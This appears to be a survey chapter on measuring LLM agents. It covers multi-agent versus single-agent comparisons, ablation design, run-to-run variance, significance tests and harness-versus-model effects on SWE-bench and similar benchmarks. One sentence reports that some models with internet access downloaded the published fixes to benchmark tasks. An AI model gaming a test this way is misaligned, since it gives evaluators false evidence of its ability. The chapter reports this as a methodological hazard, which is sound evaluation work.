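Multi-agent designs are especially hard to judge because they usually use more tokens than a single agent. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, giving all six the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next. In the debate design, two agents answer and then criticise each other. The table shows average accuracy across models and question sets.

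| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, the models had almost no room to reason. At every higher limit, the single agent either scored highest or was statistically indistinguishable from the best system. Debate came close at the highest limits, and it often scored highest with Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of the question sets.

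Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write on the basis of *C*. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

```
I(Y; C)  ≥  I(Y; M)
```

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages written from the context cannot reveal more about the answer than the context itself. An ideal single agent could always write the same messages for itself and then answer from them, so it would do at least as well as the team.

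Writing those messages would also use tokens. But real models do not use their context perfectly, so if the argument is right, teams should become more competitive when a single agent has trouble using its context. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3-30B by damaging the text it received. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the sequential team did clearly better than the single agent. But when they added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead.

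Systems with the same token limit may still use different numbers of tokens. On the harder questions, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 260 thinking tokens as a single agent and 530 in the sequential team. The single agent still scored higher, by 33.1% to 28.7%, so unequal use does not explain its lead. The experiment also leaves out tools, which let agents find information outside the original context.

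In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs on tasks that included tool use. They tested 260 configurations with standardised tools, prompts and computing budgets. Coordination helped less when a single agent already did well, and it seemed to add overhead on tasks with many tools. Teams without a central check also tended to pass on more errors. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) considers agents that talk with a user while they work, and concludes that the burden of proof is on the multi-agent design.

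### What ablations miss

Changing one component at a time can mislead, as in the example of Ana's agent. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, avoided this with a factorial experiment, which tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, where the model evaluates its own work after each step.

The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotPotQA, averaged over ten repetitions. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well the words of each answer match those of the correct answer.

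| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.233 | 0.193 |
| Tools and structured reasoning | 0.215 | 0.220 |

A researcher who added reflection to an agent with tools would find that it lowered performance, while one who removed it from an agent with all three components would find almost no effect. Both results would be correct, but only for the agent tested. The effect also depends on the task, since adding reflection to tools raised accuracy from 22% to 33% on school mathematics problems.

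When an ablation adds components one after another, the credit each component gets can depend on the order. In *ContextPilot*, long-term memory came last and seemed to add almost 10 points on BrowseComp+, but some of that gain may depend on the planning and context tools already in place. One solution is the Shapley value, which averages a component's contribution over every possible order. Liu calculated a value of +0.177 for tools on HotPotQA, +0.004 for reflection and −0.029 for planning. But a component with an average near zero can still help some agents and harm others.

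*Efficient Agents* shows how badly separate results can predict a complete agent's score. The final agent combined five search sources, which had gained ten questions when tested alone; the short history, which had gained five; a limit of eight steps, which had lost one; and fewer search queries, which had made no difference. Adding these effects to the default agent's 88 correct answers gives 102. The final agent answered 85 correctly, although it used about half as many tokens as the default. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the changes may also have interfered with each other. For instance, more search results may be less useful to an agent with fewer steps in which to read them.

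It is unclear how often components depend strongly on one another. In Liu's data, a formula that gives each component a fixed effect explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 combinations, largely because tools matter so much more than the rest. Adding a term for every pair of components made the predictions worse. With Claude Haiku 4.5, adding the other four components to tools changed the score by only 0.2 points. However, Liu's agents took at most four steps, and longer tasks give components more opportunity to affect one another. Fan and colleagues tested planning and tools with only one method of context management and one context limit, and they write that a full factorial experiment would be needed to show whether their results hold for other methods and limits.

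## How large must a difference be before it is more than chance?

If a researcher runs two agents once each on 500 tasks, a gap of two or three percentage points between their pass rates may well be due to chance. Many reported gains from new agent designs are about that size. Such a gap can come from the benchmark developers' choice of tasks, since a different selection might have favoured the other agent. It can also arise because an agent's results vary from run to run, even when nothing has changed.

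Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that only the variation between runs matters for something like a driving test with a published list of questions, because the learner has to know only those questions. With agent benchmarks, the variation due to the choice of questions matters too. An online shop choosing a coding agent, for example, cares about how well it fixes the shop's own bugs, not the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

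### Why an agent's results vary between runs

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperatures above zero, software picks the token at random according to these probabilities, so two runs soon differ. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the runs should in theory be identical.

In practice, repeated runs of the same agent are not identical, partly because computers round numbers. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.3 to the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. When a server runs a model, the order of such operations can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Tools add more variation, for example when a command finishes just before a time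 limit in one run and just after it in the next.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the model Qwen3-32B at the same task in the web framework Django, both at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one attempt, the model then wrote that it would search for a particular class, searched a single file, put new code in the wrong place and failed the task. In the other, it wrote that it would check the source code, searched a whole directory and made a correct fix. A model reads the whole history at each step, so an early difference can affect everything that follows.

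Lowering the temperature can also change how well the agent performs. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using temperature to reduce noise. Suppose, in his example of a true-or-false test, that a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, it would always answer correctly if that chance was above one half and wrongly if it was below. The variation between runs would disappear, but the variance between questions would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run would be no more precise than before, and averaging several runs would no longer help.

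### Ten runs of each agent

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation with three models in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features. They tested each model in each harness at its recommended temperature and at zero, making 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the average pass rate and the standard deviation, which measures how far individual runs typically fall from the average.

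| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

In each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, for instance, scored from 31.6% to 37.0% at its recommended temperature. The article's abstract mentions standard deviations above 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", but only three of the 12 configurations exceed that figure, all at temperature zero. The median standard deviation is about 1.5 points.

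With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. A developer who runs an agent once before and once after a useless change could easily report an improvement. Larger differences are less likely to be due to chance. Devstral-2's pass rate was almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, which chance cannot explain.

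These models are weak by current standards, and an agent that solves 95% of tasks has less room to vary. But neither harness shortens its history, so the figures exclude any variation that summaries would add. Other studies also find considerable variation. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), single-run evaluations changed the order of four models 29.3% of the time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variation in scores on three tasks to differences between runs, even after excluding runs that made no genuine attempt.

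### The standard error of a pass rate

The standard error estimates how far a measured pass rate is likely to be from the rate the agent would have on an endless supply of similar tasks. For a pass rate *p* from one run on *n* tasks, it is

```
SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

For a pass rate of 70% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 66% to 74%. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same pass rate would have a standard error of almost 5 points.

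This formula covers both kinds of chance, and repeated runs let us separate them. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, it gives a standard error of 2.1 points. The variation between runs was 1.5 points, and since the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total, the choice of tasks also contributes about 1.5. Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error to about 1.6, but no number of runs could bring it below about 1.5. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench for basing their confidence intervals only on the variation between runs.

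The standard error can also be too small. The formula treats tasks as independent, but some benchmarks have groups of related tasks. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so their results may be related too. Buran and Čadek also report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than a simple formula of this kind predicts, especially for agents.

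### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose agent A solves 350 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 335, so their pass rates are 70% and 67%. A researcher who knows only these two rates would estimate the standard error of their difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.9 points. Two equally good agents would show a gap of 3 points or more about 31% of the time.

But both agents attempted the same tasks, and the individual results contain more information.

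| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves the task** | 310 | 40 |
| **A fails** | 25 | 125 |

The agents had the same outcome on 435 tasks, so these tasks give no evidence about which is better. McNemar's exact test uses only the other 65. If the agents were equally good, each of these 65 tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25, in either direction, would be about 0.08. This p-value is much lower than 0.31 but still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points, so the agents may be equally good or A may be clearly better.

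The same 3-point gap can be stronger evidence if the agents disagree on fewer tasks. If A alone had solved 25 tasks and B alone 10, the p-value would be about 0.02. Readers therefore need each agent's result on every task, not just the two pass rates. Comparing results task by task helps because agents tend to find the same tasks hard, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks affects both agents and cancels out. The 65 disagreements in the example are 13% of the tasks, and Liu and Han found that a typical rerun of an unchanged agent also changed 13% of outcomes on 45 hard tasks.

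Leaderboards involve many such comparisons at once. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, we would expect about two pairs to show a false difference at a threshold of 0.05. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, corrected for this and found no significant difference between any two of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026. The ten were within 3.6 points of one another, while the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) compares four customer service agents on tau2-bench and finds too few tasks to distinguish the agents in any of the six pairs.

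A significance test also assumes that every recorded pass is correct. When Dong and colleagues used results from stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, the median agent lost 17.7% of its passes. The loss ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Rerunning the agents would not correct these errors, because an agent could wrongly pass the same weak test every time.

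### Picking the best run

Reporting only the best of several runs raises the score without improving the agent. If pass rates follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that adds about 2.3 points. The best of two runs would add 0.8 points, and the best of 100 would add 3.8.

Assuming a normal distribution is reasonable here, since 11 of the 12 configurations in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues passed a test for it, although ten runs are too few to prove it. In the same study, DeepSWE-preview's best run in R2E-Gym was 2.6 points above its average. A team that compared that run with a single run of a competitor would start with an unfair lead about as large as many published gains.

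Choosing the best attempt at each task raises a score much more. Over five attempts at each task, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. At least one attempt succeeded on 52.9% of tasks, and all five succeeded on 15.5%. A product can gain from extra attempts if it has a way to recognise a correct one. A researcher who uses the benchmark's hidden tests to pick the successful attempts has information that a user would not have.

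Developers can inflate scores in the same way by trying many prompts on the test tasks. Suppose a team runs 20 equally good prompts once each. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best would score about 2.8 points above the average. Rerunning the winning prompt would reveal that its lead was luck. But a prompt may also suit the benchmark's tasks, for instance because it contains a hint that helps with several of them but rarely helps elsewhere. That advantage would remain however many times the team reran the prompt, so they would have to test it on new tasks. Kapoor and colleagues warn that agents that overfit to a benchmark in this way can be fragile in real use.

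### More runs or more tasks?

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs to detect a true gap of Δ points, when the standard deviation between runs is σ:

```
runs per agent = 2 × ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ )²
```

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The second column of the table uses their median σ of 1.5. The last column gives the number of different tasks needed if each agent attempts every task once and the agents disagree on 13% of them, as in the example above.

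| True gap | Runs of 500 tasks per agent | Attempts by both agents | Tasks needed with one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 2,000 | about 400 |
| 2 points | 9 | 9,000 | about 2,600 |
| 1 point | 36 | 36,000 | about 10,200 |

Nine runs can show that A is better on these 500 tasks, while a test on 2,600 different tasks can show that A is better on tasks of this kind. Repetition also uses many tokens. The study's 60,000 attempts used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 each, so 9,000 attempts would use about 3.8 billion.

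In the table, adding tasks takes fewer attempts than repeating them, since 2,600 tasks need only 5,200 attempts, but somebody has to write and check the new tasks. Using 16 models and 99 programming problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one more answer to an old one. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed a model's confidence interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model, because models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems.

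Wang, however, finds that averaging several runs often makes comparisons much more precise. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the smallest difference that a typical comparison of two models can detect is about 11 points if it uses only the overall scores. Pairing the two models' results on each problem reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging several runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

These findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues measured the uncertainty in one model's score, much of which comes from the choice of problems. When similar models are compared on the same problems, most of the uncertainty from that choice cancels out, so variation between runs makes up a larger share of what remains. Repeated runs are therefore especially useful in ablations, where the two agents are nearly identical. They may also help more with agents than with the models Zhou and colleagues studied,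 which wrote each answer in a single step. DeepSWE-preview had mixed results over five attempts on about 37% of tasks, compared with 20% of the programming problems.

### When part of a benchmark is enough

Researchers can also save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) tested this by replaying published results. For each pair of agents, it shuffled the tasks hundreds of times, revealed a growing share of the outcomes, and checked whether they already supported the conclusion from the whole benchmark.

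A share counted as enough if it met three conditions. The rate of wrong conclusions could be at most 5% in either direction. The tasks had to represent every group in the benchmark, such as each software project, roughly in proportion to its size. At most 25% of comparisons could remain undecided.

| Benchmark | Tasks | To show which agent is ahead | To show a lead above 5 points | To show a lead above 10 points |
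|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | More than 95% | 55% | 35% |

AppWorld tests agents that operate apps through code, and 15% of it is only about 88 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, using a quarter of the tasks produced few wrong conclusions but left 94% of comparisons undecided. The share of tasks required stayed at 90% even for leads above 10 points, which suggests that the rule about representing each project mattered at least as much as how close the agents were. On SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks were enough to show which agent was ahead when each project was allowed one task fewer.

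Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. With a quarter of tau-bench's tasks, it cut the cost to 11.5% of that of the full benchmark, but it never represented all the groups properly and missed four of the five cases in which one agent led by more than 5 points.

The analysis treats the full benchmark's result as correct and every outcome as fixed. It therefore shows how many tasks a smaller test needs to reproduce the published winner, not whether the same agent would win if both agents ran again. If agent A led by one task because of luck, a good subset would reproduce that lead.

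### Agents differ more by task than overall

Two agents with similar pass rates may still be good at different things. According to Liu and Han, Srinivasan (2026) divided the variation in task outcomes into parts and found that agents' overall performance levels explained less than 3% of it, while particular pairings of agent and task explained 7% to 23%. Agents therefore differed more in which tasks they solved than in how many. In the example above, the totals for A and B differ by only 15 tasks, but the two agents have different outcomes on 65.

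Rankings can be reliable despite such small overall differences. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks and found that their rankings of complete combinations of model and harness had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, where 1 would mean that new tasks of the same kind could not change the ranking. Averaging over many tasks makes this possible. Suppose overall level accounts for 2% of the variation, pairings and chance for 40%, and task difficulty, which is the same for every agent, for the rest. With *n* tasks, the reliability is 2 / (2 + 40/*n*), which is 0.05 for one task, 0.71 for 50 and 0.96 for 500. A leaderboard also usually includes both strong and weak agents, so its ranking can be reliable as a whole even if chance decides the order of the top ten.

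Adding tasks helps less when the aim is to rank the models themselves. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.097, because each model ran in only a few harnesses. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising the projected reliability of ranking models across different kinds of work from 0.44 to 0.75.

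For the online shop, an agent's record on bugs like the shop's own may matter more than a two-point lead on a mixed benchmark. But if A solves such a bug and B does not, a single run cannot show whether A is better at that kind of task or was just lucky. Hardy and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations either, because few of the agents in their data had attempted the same task more than once.

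## How much does the harness change the result when the model stays the same?

Studies from 2026 found gaps of 1 to 28 percentage points between harnesses running the same model. The largest gaps tend to appear when one harness lacks something the model needs, or when the model and harness work badly together. Between finished coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode, the gap in pass rates is usually 5 points or less, but one harness can cost several times as much to run as another.

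Two of these studies seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that the harness can matter more than the model. In October, Liu and Han reported that changing the harness usually makes about as much difference as rerunning the same agent.

### The claim that the harness matters more than the model

Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to leading models of similar ability on long tasks, which require many steps of tool use and error recovery. They say an experiment under these conditions would refute the claim if scores varied more between models than between harnesses.

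To separate the two influences, they treat the pass rate *B* as a function of the model *M* and the harness *H*, and split its variance into three parts:

```
Var(B)  =  Var_M[ average of B over harnesses ]    (model)
         + Var_H[ average of B over models ]       (harness)
         + what remains                            (interaction)
```

The model part reflects how much models differ in average performance across all the harnesses, and the harness part reflects how much harnesses differ on average across all the models. The interaction covers effects of particular pairings of a model with a harness.

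For their experiment, the researchers chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which were within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard. They wrote three harnesses:

- H1 is deliberately minimal. It sends the whole history at every step, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call.
- H2 summarises old steps, looks up earlier steps that seem relevant, offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retries failed calls up to three times.
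- H3 adds a self-check at every step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong.

Each model attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each harness, with at most 50 steps per attempt. The table gives average pass rates. The last column and last row give variances, in squared percentage points.

| | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
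|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 1.72 |
| H2 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 1.17 |
| H3 | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

GLM-5.1, for example, averages 58.2% over the three harnesses. Its scores are 5.7 points below, 1.7 points below and 7.3 points above that average, so their variance (the mean of the squared distances) is 29.56. The three variances in the last row average 18.48, which Zhang and colleagues call the harness variance. The three in the last column average 2.37, which they call the model variance. The harness variance is 7.8 times the model variance.

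Each of these two averages includes the interaction as well as one of the formula's first two parts, as Wang and colleagues prove in their study of medical agents. Separating the parts in this grid gives about 16.7 for the harness, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction, so most of the "model variance" of 2.37 is interaction. The models' averages hardly differ, ranging from 57.2% to 59.0%.

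The grid also shows that a ranking can depend on the harness. GPT-5.4 is 2 points ahead of GLM-5.1 in H2 but 2 points behind it in H3. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine such comparisons, and the order of the models reverses in six. But three of those six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200.

Zhang and colleagues also cite public results. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists even larger gaps. Different teams produced many of these results under different conditions, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled grid about what causes the gaps.

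### Comparing a change of harness with a rerun

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. They used reruns to judge whether a gap between harnesses was large.

The study divided the usable tasks of SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest, which human annotators had expected to take over an hour each, and 447 easier ones, of which about 445 could be scored. The agents had no internet access because, in earlier runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

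On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning with the same harness and model. Changing the model changed 26%. The comparison between harnesses also includes ordinary variation between runs, so a strong harness effect should have pushed its figure above 13%.

Liu and Han also checked whether any harness reliably won particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which two harnesses had different outcomes on the same task in both rounds of runs. The same harness won both rounds in five cases and the winner changed in seven, about what chance would produce. When they instead compared the two models in the same harness, the same model won both rounds in 10 of 15 cases, but that is also too few to rule out chance.

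One harness can still be better than another when the numbers of changed outcomes are equal. If 13% of outcomes change and all the changes favour one harness, its pass rate is 13 points higher than the other's. The larger task set allows a more direct test. Where the table shows two figures, the second is from a rerun.

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
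|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

Comparing three pairs of harnesses on each of four models gives 12 differences. For eight of them, the whole 90% confidence interval lies within 5 points of zero, so a larger gap is unlikely. The other four all involve OpenCode with one of the Qwen models. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The gap for each individual model is less certain, so one of these two harnesses could still have a 3-point advantage with a particular model.

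The DeepSeek column shows why the reruns were necessary. In the first run, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who had done only the second run could have reported that OpenCode was better, but over both runs together the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

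The harness also made little difference outside code repair, at least for one model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted 400 spreadsheet tasks twice in each harness, and the intervals rule out gaps between harnesses of more than 2 points. On 150 data analysis questions, Claude Code led in the first run but came last in the rerun.

### When a particular pairing matters

The clearest exception is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 7.9 points below Claude Code and 9.2 below mini-SWE-agent on the larger task set. A likely reason is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not ask the model to continue when a reply reached the 32,000-token limit. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way and 33 of them failed, usually before the model had changed any files.

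Liu and Han tested this explanation in two ways. First, they made OpenCode send the same request to continue that Claude Code uses, and reran 41 affected tasks. The pass rate rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. Second, they raised the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 tasks, and the number of successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time.

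The cut-off replies probably explain only part of OpenCode's deficit. When the researchers excluded every task on which either harness had reached a limit or lost an attempt to a technical fault, OpenCode still scored 3.4 points below Claude Code and 4.6 below mini-SWE-agent.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. It solved 27 of them in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the easier tasks, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. Liu and Han do not identify a cause for the 14-point lead. It is the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks, so it probably overstates the true gap.

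The effect of a model's settings can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off thinking for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its pass rate on the hardest tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. A study of whether thinking helps this model could therefore reach different conclusions in different harnesses, although the small increases may be due to chance.

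### Is the small model variance in the grid just noise?

In the grid by Zhang and colleagues, the model variance of 2.37 is so small that variation between runs could account for much of it. Their appendix gives both runs of each combination:

| | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 52, 53 | 55, 55 | 52, 52 |
| H2 | 57, 56 | 59, 58 | 59, 59 |
| H3 | 66, 65 | 64, 63 | 61, 60 |

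No two runs differ by more than one task. At face value, noise contributes only about 0.1 to the model variance, and the reported differences between models are nearly all real.

But this agreement is surprisingly close. In Liu and Han's data, a rerun changed about 7% of outcomes with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, and 13% at the median on the hardest tasks. If 7% of outcomes changed at random, two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by 2 or 3 points, and the chance of all nine pairs being within one point would be about one in 2,000. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why their runs agree so closely.

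If their agents vary as much as Liu and Han's, noise would make up between half and nearly all of the model variance of 2.37. When 7% of 100 outcomes change between runs, the difference between two runs has a variance of 7, so a single run has a variance of 3.5 and an average of two runs has 1.75. Measuring the three models' distances from their own average reduces this by a third, to about 1.2. With 13% changing, the figure is about 2.2.

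This would not weaken the claim that the harness mattered more in this experiment. The harness variance would contain the same amount of noise, but that amount is small compared with 18.48. Subtracting the noise from both variances would raise the ratio above 7.8, because the models would differ even less than they seem to. The exact ratio would mean little, since dividing by a number close to zero gives unstable results.

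The reversals in the rankings are more doubtful. Three of the nine comparisons reverse in the first run and six in the second. But the improvement from H1 to H3 is too consistent to be noise. All three models improved at both stages, by an average of 10 points in total.

### Why the two studies give different answers

The studies compared different kinds of harness. Zhang and colleagues included one that deliberately lacks retries, summaries and checks, while Liu and Han used three products that their developers had improved over many releases. Results can differ a lot between a bare harness and a full one but only a little between good ones. Even without H1, however, the harness variance in the grid is about 3.3 times the model variance, mainly because GLM-5.1 gained 9 points from H2 to H3.

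The limits on each attempt probably matter too. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps and 4,096 tokens per reply, while Liu and Han allowed 300 steps and, in OpenCode, replies almost eight times as long. When steps are scarce, a harness that avoids wasting them has a large advantage. Zhang and colleagues report that agents in H1 often ran out of steps after finding a plausible fix.

Pass rates in the grid are low even in the best harness, which also suggests that these conditions held the models back. The highest was GLM-5.1's 65.5% in H3. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest of Liu and Han's seven models, solved about 67% of 490 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, even though that harness has none of H3's checks. The two task sets differ but have almost the same share of hard tasks.

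The ratio also depends on how much the chosen models differ. Zhang and colleagues picked three that were nearly equal, so model variance was bound to be small. Liu and Han's models range from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Claude Opus 5.5, and the same calculation on the four models in their larger task set gives a model variance about 16 times the harness variance. Neither ratio therefore holds for agents in general.

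Liu and Han's comparison with reruns avoids this problem because it needs only one model at a time, but its result applies only to the harnesses tested. Someone choosing between Claude Code and OpenCode can expect a small difference in pass rate with most models. The result is less useful to a researcher comparing a new agent with a basic loop written for the same paper, because that comparison is closer to H1 against H3.

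### Other evidence

Several other studies varied both the harness and the model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then ran three models in several harnesses on the 642 that remained. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested whether agents in a simulated bank followed the bank's rules. Liu and Han, and Wang and colleagues, also cite Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* and the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, both from June 2026.

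| Study | Design | Effect of the harness | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 harnesses, 50 tasks, one run | Gaps of 2 and 8 points | Gaps of 4 to 10 points |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 harnesses, 642 tasks, one counted attempt each | Gaps of 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points | Explains about 9 times as much variation as the harness |
| Starace | Preregistered comparison on GAIA | Gaps of up to 28 points | Significant interaction with the harness |
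| *Agents' Last Exam* | Mostly single runs | 5 harnesses within 4.9 points | 12 models within 16.8 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 models, 5 harnesses, 107 medical tasks, 3 runs | 12% of variation, plus 12% for the interaction | 58% of variation |
| Huyut | 4 models, 5 harnesses, 156 banking cases, one run | Gaps of 1.9 to 11.5 points | Ranking changes with the harness |

In most of these studies, the choice of model affects the result more than the choice of harness, but not all the comparisons are fair. *Agents' Last Exam* compares the range of scores across twelve models with the range across only five harnesses. Even if models and harnesses varied equally, we would expect the range across twelve to be about 40% wider. As Liu and Han point out, the benchmark also has no reruns, so we can't tell how much of a 4.9-point range is chance.

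Results from Dan and colleagues help test the claim by Zhang and colleagues. Across mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling scored 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. With all three models included, the model variance is about 4.6 times the harness variance. But the claim is only about similar models, and Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two. With GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 alone, both variances are below 0.5 and roughly equal, so neither the model nor the harness made much difference. Both models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for the model or the harness to change the result.

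The scores in the medical study are more spread out. Under the measure that Zhang and colleagues use, the harness variance was 0.18 to 0.64 times the model variance on the four types of task. When Wang and colleagues restricted the analysis to their three main models, the harness variance exceeded the model variance on only one type of task, finding facts in long patient records, where it was 1.45 times as large. On tasks that used hospital websites, GPT-OSS-120B completed 26% with Claude Code and no more than 3% with any other harness.

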